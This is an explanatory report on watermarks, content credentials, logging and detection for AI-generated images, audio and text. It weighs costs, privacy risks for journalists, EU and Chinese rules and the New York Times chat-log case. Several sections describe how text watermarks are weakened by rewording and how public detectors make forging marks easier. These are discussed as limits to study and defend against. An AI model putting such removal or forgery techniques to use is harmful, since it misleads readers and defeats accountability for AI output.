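Pixel Seal's PSNR of 48.9 decibels corresponds to a typical change of 0.9, less than one step on the scale. But PSNR averages over the whole picture, so a few visible blotches barely affect it. Souček and colleagues therefore also report a noticeability score, estimated by a program trained on an internal user study. A score of 1 means that 75% of observers would see a difference.

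The table shows their results on 1,000 AI-generated images. InvisMark comes from Microsoft, TrustMark from Adobe and the two Video Seal versions from Meta. The last column gives the share of the hidden message that the detector read correctly after a crop, JPEG compression and a brightness change. Guessing would give 50%.

| Watermark | Message length (bits) | PSNR | Noticeability | Bits read correctly after edits |
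|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 256 | 48.9 | 0.34 | 91% |
| InvisMark | 94 | 46.6 | 0.26 | 94% |
| TrustMark-P | 100 | 49.0 | 0.19 | 52% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 | 48.7 | 0.45 | 69% |
| Video Seal 0.0 | 96 | 53.7 | 1.07 | 74% |

Video Seal 0.0 has the best PSNR in the table but the most visible mark. TrustMark-P's mark is the hardest to see, but its message is close to unreadable after the edits. InvisMark's mark is harder to see than Pixel Seal's and its message is more readable after the edits, but the message is much shorter and survives cropping and rotation less well.

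A provider can also trade durability for a less visible mark within a single system. On real photographs, a version of Pixel Seal trained to hide its mark better lowered the noticeability score from 0.44 to 0.30, but the share of bits the detector read after edits fell from 94% to 86%.

### What people see

Google's blind test is the best evidence on images. Gowal and colleagues showed raters one picture at a time, marked or unmarked, and asked them to look for artifacts. This is closer to ordinary viewing than a side-by-side comparison, because people who see an AI picture don't see the unmarked original. For each of eight watermarks, they collected 5,000 ratings each of marked and unmarked pictures. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners added the fewest visible artifacts.

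With that many ratings, the margin of error on the difference is at most about two percentage points if the ratings are independent, so the test could miss a watermark that spoiled one picture in a hundred. The raters also found fewer artifacts from Video Seal 1.0 than from InvisMark, the reverse of the order in Meta's noticeability scores. The two companies used different pictures, but the mismatch is still a reason to treat the estimated scores as rough.

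Some images are harder to watermark than the averages suggest. Gowal and colleagues list logos with a few uniform colours, black-and-white images, slow gradients, pixel art and sparse drawings. Requiring an invisible mark in such images makes the watermark less robust overall, and they note that leaving some content unmarked would ease the trade-off. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) say in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* that robust techniques for pure black-and-white images are still lacking. A provider can easily mark the factory picture but would have more trouble with the heat pump company's two-colour logo.

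In exchange, the mark usually survives editing. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 common changes, such as cropping, rotation, noise and filters, to 10,000 photographs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, their SynthID detector caught 99.98% of the marked photographs, while the next best system caught 90.6%. With every change at its most severe setting, SynthID still caught 99.7%.

Google aims to keep the time needed to add a watermark to a single-digit percentage of the time needed to generate the image. Detection may cost more in total, because platforms and search engines could end up checking most of what people post.

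### Video and sound

Marking every frame of a video separately would be slow, so Meta's Pixel Seal averages part of the calculation over four neighbouring frames. This makes marking up to 2.2 times faster and leaves picture quality, as measured by PSNR, unchanged. Meta also uses invisible video watermarks in production. According to its *Video invisible watermarking at scale* (2025), Meta built a system on ordinary processors (CPUs) that performs comparably to one on GPUs and is cheaper to operate.

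Video compression damages the mark more than JPEG compression does. On real videos, Pixel Seal's detector read 86% of the bits correctly after compression and 68% after a combination of edits. At 68%, it can no longer recover the message reliably, but it can still detect the mark, because the odds of matching 174 of 256 bits by chance are below one in 100 million.

The tests for audio are much smaller. In Juvela (2026), *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, 26 people compared speech recordings with watermarked versions on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means no difference. AudioSeal, Meta's audio watermark, scored −0.14, with a margin of error of 0.46. That is consistent with no loss, but also with a loss of 0.6 points, so this test can't show that the watermark is inaudible.

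Two other studies also suggest that watermarking barely affects how audio sounds. In *DualMark* (2025), 16 listeners scored AI-generated audio out of 100. Clips from one generator averaged 63.9 with AudioSeal and 62.2 without it, and clips from another averaged 67.7 with it and 64.2 without. A watermark is unlikely to improve a recording, so the differences are probably noise. *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026) also found AudioSeal close to imperceptible in a listening test.

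The AudioSeal watermark survives ordinary compression but not neural codecs, which compress speech into very little data and then reconstruct it. In Juvela's tests, its detector caught every marked clip after heavy MP3 compression. After either of two recent neural codecs, Mimi and SNAC, it caught about 1%, no more than its false positive rate. Juvela's own watermark survived those codecs at least 80% of the time, and its listening scores were as close to the originals as AudioSeal's. But it did worse than AudioSeal against MP3 compression and added noise.

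### Certificates, websites and expiry dates

The AI company signs the factory picture when its software creates it, so the heat pump company gets that credential for free, but keeping it takes work. Many websites automatically make several sizes of each picture for phones and laptops. IPTC advises publishers to sign every version and to reconfigure any system that deletes metadata. If the company does neither, its own website will probably remove the credential before anyone shares the picture.

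A publisher that wants to add its own name needs a second certificate, which costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars or euros a year. IPTC expects most of the expense to come from fitting the signing software into the newsroom's systems. C2PA notes in its guidance for developers that the record, called a manifest, can be large next to a small JPEG, and lets them compress the manifest.

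Content credentials can also stop passing checks because the certificates behind them expire, sometimes within months. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a picture from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file. An older version of the C2PA specification had promised that a camera's manifest "would remain valid indefinitely". US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so an archive that relies on credentials would have to plan for certificates expiring.

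One remedy for lost credentials is to store a copy of the manifest in an online database and hide its reference number in a watermark. Young and colleagues recommend this because the watermark can lead back to the full signed record. It adds the cost of the database, which IPTC warns can be expensive to maintain. Watermarks are also proprietary, so a checking program has to query every registered company's system in turn.

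### What the platforms keep

Most credentials go missing on social media. Indicator, an online publication that covers digital deception, published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on five platforms in autumn 2025, and only 169 were labelled correctly. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

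Much of the failure comes from mismatched formats, as IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* shows in the March results. Google and OpenAI put the AI label inside a C2PA manifest, while Meta's generator used an older, unsigned metadata field. LinkedIn read the manifests but not Meta's field, so it labelled everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Instagram seemed to do the opposite. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret Google's more complex manifests.

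Indicator counted labels, but a labeled file may have lost its manifest. LinkedIn shows a small "cr" pin on pictures with valid credentials, but the copy it serves has no manifest, according to IPTC. A reporter who saved the factory picture from the company's LinkedIn page could check only the watermark. Both audits predate the EU's marking duty, which binds AI providers but not the platforms that carry their output.

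### Could a credential expose its maker?

The AI company's credential on the factory picture doesn't have to name the press officer. The privacy dispute is mostly about ordinary recordings, where a credential in the same format can identify the person using the camera.

The human rights group WITNESS describes seven scenarios of misuse in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (July 2026). Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes one at length. In it, a documentary filmmaker uses editing software with C2PA because her distributors require it. She enters her name, email address and country during installation. By default, the software adds her account details to every file she exports, and the setting that stops this is in an advanced panel she has never opened.

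She then films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition, and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad, but her name is attached to it. She hasn't used AI at any point.

WITNESS also warns that credentials could build up into a profile of somebody's work, and that checking a file can leave a record of who looked at it. A government could go further and require journalists to attach a registered identity before publishing, which the specification would already allow. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* reviews ways of connecting government identity systems to the format.

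Supporters of credentials reply that nobody has to give a name. CAWG, which writes the identity add-on, describes it in *Identity Assertion* (2024) as something that "can be added" to a manifest. IPTC also stresses that nobody has to enter identifying details. But the filmmaker's field was optional too, and she was exposed because the software maker had switched it on. Software makers could remove most of that risk at little expense by leaving the field off by default and showing users the name when they export.

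Market pressure is harder to fix. IPTC hopes people will eventually take a missing credential as a sign that content may be untrustworthy. If that happens, anyone who leaves the credential off to stay safe will lose credibility.

Another reply is redaction, which the specification allows. IPTC acknowledges that few tools do it well yet, and for now it advises newsrooms to strip all credentials from incoming material at publication and re-sign the result in their own name. This protects the source from the public, but not from anyone who intercepts the original file or compels the newsroom to identify her. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) addresses that last problem, using the example of a photographer who documents abuses for a news agency that would rather not be able to identify him. It describes ways to sign that range from pseudonyms to full anonymity.

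Some privacy features also weaken the evidence. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photo's location out of the hash so that the owner can delete it later without breaking the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location to a false one, and a certified checking program displayed it without a warning. C2PA also made it optional to check whether a certificate has been revoked, partly because an online check can reveal what somebody is looking at. Nikon revoked a camera's certificate in November 2025 after a user signed an AI image with it. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid.

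At present, the filmmaker could remove her name by re-saving the clip, if she knew it was there. Under the remedy for lost credentials, her software would also store the manifest in a database and hide its reference number in the footage, so somebody could look up her name even after she had deleted the metadata. AI companies that link their marks this way can avoid the problem by leaving personal details out of the stored copy, because Article 50(2) requires only that software can detect the output as artificial.

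## What does logging cost?

Website software and screenshots can strip a credential from a file, but they can't affect a log, because whoever ran the model keeps it. Logging software records the words after the model has produced them, so it doesn't change the output or the probabilities behind it. It also needs no entropy, so it works as well on a column of sums as on a press release. The costs come from keeping the record.

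### What a useful log holds

Suppose the published press release states that the European Investment Bank lent the heat pump company 40 million euros, and the bank complains that it lent nothing. The company wants to know how the sentence got there, and each field of a good log provides part of the explanation.

| Field | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Time | Whether the model wrote the sentence before or after the company corrected its notes on funding |
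| Model version | Which model to test for the same mistake |
| Prompt | Whether the press officer supplied the loan herself |
| Output | Whether the model wrote the sentence or somebody added it later |
| Tool calls | Whether the model took the loan from a web page it had searched |
| User or account reference | Who made the request |

Logging tool calls matters most for agents. If an agent emails a press release to forty journalists a week early, a watermark in the email can't show which instruction or web page led the agent to send it.

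A log is weak evidence if its keeper can quietly edit it. One safeguard is to store a hash of the previous entry in each new one. Changing an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in the next entry. To hide the change, someone would have to rewrite every later entry, and an outsider who had saved a recent hash could still detect it.

### What the law requires

The AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. A chatbot that drafts press releases isn't one, but a program that ranks applicants for the factory's 300 jobs probably is, because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use.

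According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logged events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. The article doesn't mention prompts or outputs. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For the recruitment program, it might be enough to record that version 4 gave applicant 212 a score of 0.61, without logging the applicant's CV.

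Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer's duty applies "to the extent such logs are under their control". Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

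*AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, calls the Act's six-month minimum a legal baseline for companies' retention schedules. The GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, forbids companies to keep personal data longer than necessary. A company can cite the Act for keeping its logs for six months, but if it keeps them for five years, it has to justify the extra time.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by their start date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The heat pump company could therefore buy a recruitment program in 2027 and perhaps never need a compliant log. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities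 have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The same regulation lets the AI Office order a company under its supervision to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance with the Act. This power could affect ordinary chatbots.

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require a visible label on AI content that could mislead the public. Under Article 9, in the English version in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), a user may ask for a copy without that label. The provider may agree once its service agreement makes the user's own labelling duties clear, but must then store the relevant logs for at least six months.

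In the Chinese text of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), the logs include information about who received the content, a detail the translation omits. The file's metadata must still carry the provider's name or code and a content number, so an official who found an unlabelled picture online could probably trace it to a person if the metadata had survived.

The regulator also said it had not made hidden marks in text or watermarks in media files compulsory because they were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. The EU's Code of Practice does the opposite, making watermarks compulsory and logs optional.

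### The storage bill

Assume that a chatbot handles a billion exchanges a day and that each takes 4 kilobytes, roughly enough for the 400-word press release, its prompt and the other fields. Then

1 billion × 4 kilobytes = 4 terabytes a day

4 terabytes × 182.5 days = 730 terabytes in six months

At 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, which was Amazon's list price for standard cloud storage for years, storing 730 terabytes costs about $17,000 a month, or $200,000 a year. That is about 55 cents per million exchanges. Backups and a search index might multiply the bill by five, but it would still be small for a company with that many users.

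An agent session can take much more storage than a chat. An agent that works through a million tokens of files and web pages handles about 4 megabytes of text, so a million such sessions a day would take as much storage as the billion chats. Providers could save space by storing a hash of each file the agent read, but an investigator would then need the original file to learn what was in it.

### The New York Times order

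The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep its chat logs so that the newspaper could look for evidence of infringement. The order required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*.

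OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most companies that build on its models. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers with a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or the answers. If the press officer had deleted the chat from her own Plus account, OpenAI would have kept her draft, but it would have erased the draft as usual if she had used a company Enterprise account.

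The broad preservation duty ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement between OpenAI and the news outlets. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to continue saving the output of certain agreed accounts. OpenAI says the remaining user data is a limited set from April to September 2025 that only a small legal and security team can open.

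Meanwhile, the newspapers were trying to get the logs through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side has to hand over relevant records. They first sought 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million and estimated that anonymising them would take about 12 weeks, according to The Decoder (2025). In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

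Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that her rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law".

OpenAI had argued that 99.99% of the transcripts had nothing to do with the dispute, which would leave about 2,000 relevant conversations out of 20 million. The judges replied that the rest could matter too, because OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use might depend on them. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that, on privacy, the judges relied on the sample being small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI keeps, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting use of the material. Stein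 also treated an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls as different, because ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily.

Identifying details are hard to remove reliably from free text. Software can delete the press officer's name and phone number, but her prompt would still mention a new heat pump factory, its town and its opening month, which is enough to identify her employer and probably her. If the software failed like this on one conversation in a thousand, 20,000 conversations would still be traceable.

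In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence. They accuse it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's output for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI didn't immediately comment to the Associated Press, whose report ABC News published as *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). At the start of November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case needs a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

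OpenAI has thus had to defend both keeping conversations and deleting them. A retention period fixed by law would help a company defend deleting on schedule, but it wouldn't end the conflict, because a court can order the company to keep records longer.

### Break-ins and zero-retention contracts

The longer a provider keeps its logs, the more harm a break-in can do. If a provider handled a billion exchanges a day, a thief who copied a 30-day log would get 30 billion exchanges, and a six-month log would yield about 180 billion. A thief who stole a watermark key could forge the mark until the provider changed the key, but would learn nothing about users. A provider has no comparable remedy after people's questions about their illnesses or divorces leak.

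Hospitals and law firms owe confidentiality to patients and clients, so they have a strong reason to want the provider to keep no logs. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider has no logs for a thief to steal or a court to demand, which is why the 2025 court order did not affect customers with these contracts. A law that made every provider store prompts and outputs for six months would end such contracts. A law firm could then run an open-weight model on its own machines, but it might have to accept a weaker model.

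The AI Act doesn't go that far. Its duties cover only logs under a company's control, so a hospital could probably keep a high-risk system's log on its own servers, under the same access rules as its patient records, while the provider kept nothing. An investigator would then request the log from the hospital. This looks like the best arrangement for confidential work, although it moves the expense to the hospital, and a small clinic may protect its servers less well than a large AI company.

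### Searching the log instead of marking the text

A provider that keeps its logs can use them to recognise its own model's text without a watermark. Krishna and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, as a defence against people who reword AI text to hide its origin. The provider stores everything its model writes. When somebody submits a passage, the software finds the most similar stored answer and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold.

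Krishna and colleagues tried two measures of similarity. For one, a neural network turned each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software compared the directions of the vectors:

score = the largest value, over all stored answers i, of (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|)

Here y′ is the vector for the submitted passage and yᵢ the vector for a stored answer. An exact copy scores 1, and a paraphrase usually scores a little less. The other measure, BM25, worked better. It is a standard search-engine method that scores texts by the words they share, giving rare words more weight.

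The tests used models that are now out of date, but the method doesn't depend on the model. With 3,000 stored answers and a false positive rate of 1%, BM25 found 96% to 98% of heavily reworded answers, while a green-list watermark survived the same rewording only about half the time. As the database grew from 1 million to 15 million stored texts, the share of reworded passages that lookup found fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for texts modelled on books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for texts modelled on Wikipedia. Lookup found less than a quarter of 20-token passages, but the rate levelled off at about 50 tokens, a quarter of the length at which the Code of Practice requires a watermark.

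Lookup would be much harder at the scale of a modern service. In six months, the chatbot in the storage calculation would produce over 180 billion answers, about 12,000 times as many as the largest database in the study. Each stored answer is another chance for a false match with a passage the chatbot didn't write. If false matches were independent, keeping the overall false positive rate at 1% would require the chance of matching any one stored answer to stay below about 7 in 10 billion with 15 million answers, and below about 5 in 100 trillion with 180 billion. The provider would have to raise the threshold and would miss more paraphrases. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, a 2023 survey, also cites a test in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut lookup's accuracy by 75%.

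Lookup doesn't lower the quality of the writing, but it lets outsiders search the log. Krishna and colleagues acknowledged the privacy risk of allowing yes-or-no searches of all of a model's answers. A competitor who suspected that the heat pump company was about to close a plant could submit an invented announcement and learn whether somebody had drafted something similar. Providers could reduce the risk by refusing short passages and limiting the number of searches per person.

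Outsiders also have to trust the result. In the New York Times case, OpenAI offered to run the searches itself, but the plaintiffs couldn't have checked whether the results were complete. A regulator who got the answer "no match" from a lookup service would have the same problem unless the provider opened its logs. With a watermark, the provider could give the regulator the key and a detector without revealing anyone's conversations.

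Lookup stops working once the provider deletes its copy. A user who wanted to pass off a chatbot's text as his own could delete the chat and wait 30 days, whereas a watermark would remain in the text. The database would also never include text generated for zero-retention customers or by an open-weight model run at home.

A provider could limit the damage from a leak by storing hashes of every run of, say, eight words instead of the text. It could still detect word-for-word copying, but a user could avoid detection by changing one word in every eight.

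## How much accountability do the marks buy?

Changing one word in every eight would defeat a log of hashes, but a watermark becomes undetectable more gradually. OpenAI published figures on this when it announced textGrain on 5 October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. OpenAI called the rates "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the model has little choice of words.

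Editing does more damage. In a separate test on 400-token passages, the detector caught 92% of the originals, 66% after a tenth of the words were replaced with synonyms, and 17% after a quarter were replaced. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article in the newspaper China Science Daily, reports these results alongside an interview with Xiang Li, first author on OpenAI's technical report.

The drop is steep because the evidence in each word depends on the words before it. A scheme like Claude's computes the seed from the previous four words, so the detector can recompute it only if all four are unchanged. If an editor changes a quarter of the words at random, the chance that a given word and the four before it are all unchanged is 0.75⁵, or 24%. If she changes a tenth, the chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

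Longer passages can make up for the evidence lost when words are changed. If the detector's scores follow a bell curve, passages with a quarter of their words changed would have to be about seven times as long for the detector to catch them as often as the originals. That is nearly 3,000 tokens, or about 2,200 words, and few press releases are that long.

textGrain probably suffers more from editing than some of its rivals. The thresholds that *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* gives for unedited text get stricter when only a share ε of the tokens still carries the mark. If Δ is the chance of a less likely word at a typical token, a text of n tokens then needs ε × Δ to be well above 1/√n with textGrain, and ε² × Δ to be well above 1/n with Gumbel-max. For 10,000 tokens and a Δ of 10%, ignoring constants, about 10% of the tokens must survive with textGrain and about 3% with Gumbel-max.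 The paper also describes a more efficient detector than the one in OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could perhaps find more edited text without changing the mark.

Other providers may already do better. Mistral found that its own scheme detected a larger share of marked answers than textGrain did, with a similar loss of variety, but it ran that comparison itself.

### How many flags are right?

How likely a positive result is to be right depends on the detector's false positive and false negative rates and on how much of the text an editor checks is marked.

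Suppose the local news site has access to OpenAI's detector and checks 1,000 unedited passages of 200 tokens, of which 100 carry the mark. The detector catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 900, which is 9. So 80 of the 89 flags, or 90%, are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 passages carry the mark, the detector catches 8 and wrongly flags about 10, so only 45% of the flags are right. In general,

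share of flags that are right = m × d / (m × d + (1 − m) × f)

where m is the share of passages that carry the mark, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate.

| Passages | False positive rate | Marked, out of 1,000 | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, 200 tokens | 1% | 100 | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| Unedited, 200 tokens | 1% | 10 | 8 | 9.9 | 45% |
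| Unedited, 200 tokens | 0.1% | 10 | 5.3 | 1 | 84% |
| A quarter of words changed, 400 tokens | 1% | 100 | 17 | 9 | 65% |
| A quarter of words changed, 400 tokens | 1% | 10 | 1.7 | 9.9 | 15% |

The figures for a false positive rate of 0.1% are estimates, again based on a bell curve. Tightening the threshold from 1% to 0.1% removes nine in ten of the wrong flags but also a third of the correct ones. The 1% setting may be fine for an editor deciding whether to phone the heat pump company. A teacher deciding whether to accuse a student needs the stricter one, and even then about one flag in six would be wrong if only one essay in a hundred carried a mark.

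The Decoder (2024) reported that OpenAI, which was still holding back an earlier watermark, was concerned that a false positive rate that looks low for a single text still matters across large volumes. A school system that checked 100,000 honest essays at a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them.

Wrong flags also become more likely when people run more tests. A teacher who splits an unmarked essay into ten passages and tests each at a 1% false-positive rate has nearly a 10% chance of getting at least one wrong flag. The Code of Practice will create a similar problem in February 2027, when signatories must have a way for detectors to work across companies. If the news site checks each passage for six companies' marks, each at a 1% false-positive rate, an unmarked passage has a 5.9% chance of being flagged. If 10 of 1,000 passages are marked, the site will get about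 58 wrong flags and 8 right ones. As with a detector that tries many keys, raising the threshold reduces wrong flags but misses more marked text.

Detection is far more reliable for images. If 10 of 1,000 images were marked, Google's detector would find all 10 and wrongly flag about one other, based on the error rates Gowal and colleagues measured.

### Detectors that need no mark

The news site could also use software that recognises AI text by its style. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four such detectors on a large collection of human and AI text that varied in length and topic. The commercial products did better than the open-source one. Pangram, one of the commercial products, almost never mislabelled human text as AI or AI text as human. It stayed largely accurate on passages under 50 words and on text that had gone through tools meant to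 make AI writing look human. It was the only one of the four that could keep false positives at or below 0.5% without losing its ability to catch AI text.

These results come from one collection of texts and from models that are now over a year old. A style detector has no mathematical guarantee, so its error rate on a new kind of writing is unknown until somebody measures it. The provider of a watermark can calculate its false positive rate in advance, and the mark identifies the provider.

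But if the question is only whether a machine wrote the text, a good style detector works on every company's models without their cooperation, and it seems to work on passages too short for a watermark. Aaronson, who proposed the Gumbel-max watermarking scheme, writes in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that he mostly refers colleagues to Pangram, a style detector, when they suspect their students of using AI. So the accountability that a text watermark adds consists mainly of the company's name and a known error rate.

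### What a flag shows

Suppose the press officer writes the factory release herself, in German, and asks Claude to translate it. Claude picks every English word, so the translation carries the mark as strongly as a release Claude had made up. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned communications teams about this case and about releases that Claude only tidies up or formats. Anthropic's help page also acknowledges the problem, describing a detected mark as a signal that Claude processed the content and noting that somebody may have changed the content afterwards.

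Article 50 exempts standard editing, such as correcting grammar, but Anthropic adds its mark at the model level, whatever the task (The Next Web, 2026). A text can therefore carry a mark that the law never required, and a flag alone doesn't show that the publisher had something to disclose.

Some users fear that readers will draw that conclusion anyway. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* quotes a user who had supplied "the instructions, context, decisions, and countless refinements" and regarded Claude as only the tool. Another user replied that the only reason to object to watermarks is to lie to people. Some objectors may well want to hide their use of AI, but they are right about the evidence, because a detector can't tell the first user's text from one that Claude wrote after a one-line request.

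According to 樊, OpenAI lists four things its mark can't show: how much of a text a human wrote, who owns the copyright or bears legal liability, which account produced it, and whether it is true. All four limits apply to the press release about the European Investment Bank loan. If someone at the heat pump company added the sentence about the 40 million euros to a marked draft by hand, the detector would still flag the release, and the bank might blame the chatbot for a sentence the chatbot didn't write.

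Better detectors can narrow this down a little. A detector that scores a whole document can miss a marked passage, because the unmarked words around it add noise but no evidence. A 200-token passage that scores 6 standard deviations above chance on its own raises the score of a 2,000-token document, otherwise written by hand, by only about 2 standard deviations, which is too little to detect at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Sander and colleagues therefore built TextSeal to search for marked stretches separately, and it still detects the mark with high confidence when only a tenth of the document is marked. An editor could then learn which paragraphs came from the model. The method still couldn't show whether a model wrote a single disputed sentence about a loan, because one sentence is too short to test.

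The mark also identifies only the company, not the user. Claude's contains no customer identity, prompt or conversation data, according to InfoQ (2026), and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark. This protects users, but an investigator who wants to find the person behind a marked text needs the provider's logs. If those are gone, the investigator has only the name of a company with hundreds of millions of customers.

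### What a missing mark shows

A clean result shows very little. In the first example, 10% of the passages carried the mark. Of the 911 that the detector didn't flag, 20 carry it, or 2.2%, so the test did make OpenAI's involvement less likely. With a quarter of the words changed, 83 of the 974 unflagged passages are marked, or 8.5%, which is hardly different from the 10% before the test.

Even the better of these results concerns only one company. The passage could come from another provider's model, an open-weight model with no mark, or an older version that predates the watermark. It could also be too short. Anthropic adds that some of its older models may not carry the mark reliably when a customer has changed the settings for how randomly the model picks its words.

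People can also remove marks on purpose. Aaronson, who has every reason to defend watermarking, writes that this takes only a little extra work. He mentions a theoretical result that, under plausible assumptions, no watermark for language models can be foolproof. He is more hopeful about semantic watermarks, which mark the ideas in a text instead of its words. These should be harder to remove, though there is no guarantee.

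Li expects textGrain to help mainly against people who copy AI text and pass it on unchanged, and to do little against carefully reworked text. There are probably many such copiers, and catching them has some value. But the risks named in the recital behind Article 50 include fraud, impersonation and manipulation at scale, and people who do those things for a living have the strongest reason to rework the text. The marks that survive will come disproportionately from people who weren't hiding anything, such as a press officer who didn't know her translation carried one.

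### Who may run the detectors

Anthropic offers its watermark detector in a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups, and to some businesses that have to check their own output. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case. It says it keeps the tool off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Google has also restricted detection, and Aaronson says this made its watermark of limited use to academics who had been begging him for a way to check their students' work.

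Li gives another reason for keeping detectors closed. Someone with unlimited access could keep rewording a text and resubmitting it until the detector no longer found the mark. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured how much a public detector would help such a person. The detector helped them remove the mark only when they wanted to change very little of the text, because ordinary rewriting removes the mark without a detector. Forgery was the bigger danger, since a detector that published detailed scores made it much easier to put a provider's mark on text its model never wrote.

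One remedy for forgery is to watermark with two keys and publish only one. Anyone can test a text with the public key, while the provider tests it with both. A forger who tunes a text to pass the public test strengthens only half of the signal, and the provider can spot the imbalance. Milis and colleagues caught most of the forgeries this way. However, the public detector is weaker than the provider's. If the software splits the tokens evenly between the keys, the public detector needs about twice as much text to reach the same confidence.

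Publishing a detector doesn't by itself make the evidence trustworthy. *DHMark* (2026) distinguishes public detection, where anyone can run the test, from public verifiability, where outsiders can also be sure that only the provider could have made the mark. As long as the key is private, everyone else has to take the provider's word for the result. This is a problem if a marked text has defamed someone, because the provider may be the one facing the complaint. *DHMark* describes one approach, PVMark, in which the provider uses a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran its private detector correctly without revealing the key.

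Public tools can already check pictures and sound for marks. OpenAI has a web page that checks images and audio for its marks, and Anthropic offers a free checker for the credentials in files that Claude makes. Such checks have helped journalists. In January 2026, after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, a picture of him between two American drug enforcement agents spread across social media. Wired ran it through Google's detector, which found the SynthID watermark. That was enough to show that the picture wasn't a real photograph, and nobody needed to trace the person who made it.

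### What labels do to readers

Most people will never run a detector. They will only see whether a platform or publisher has added a label based on a mark or credential.

Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested the effect of such a label in two survey experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated a headline as less accurate when it was labelled "AI-generated", whether or not it was true and whether a human or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling the headline "false", and arose largely because people assumed that an AI had written the whole article without supervision. A flag on the press officer's translation would invite the same mistake, and the company would lose some credibility for no good reason if an honest release were labelled.

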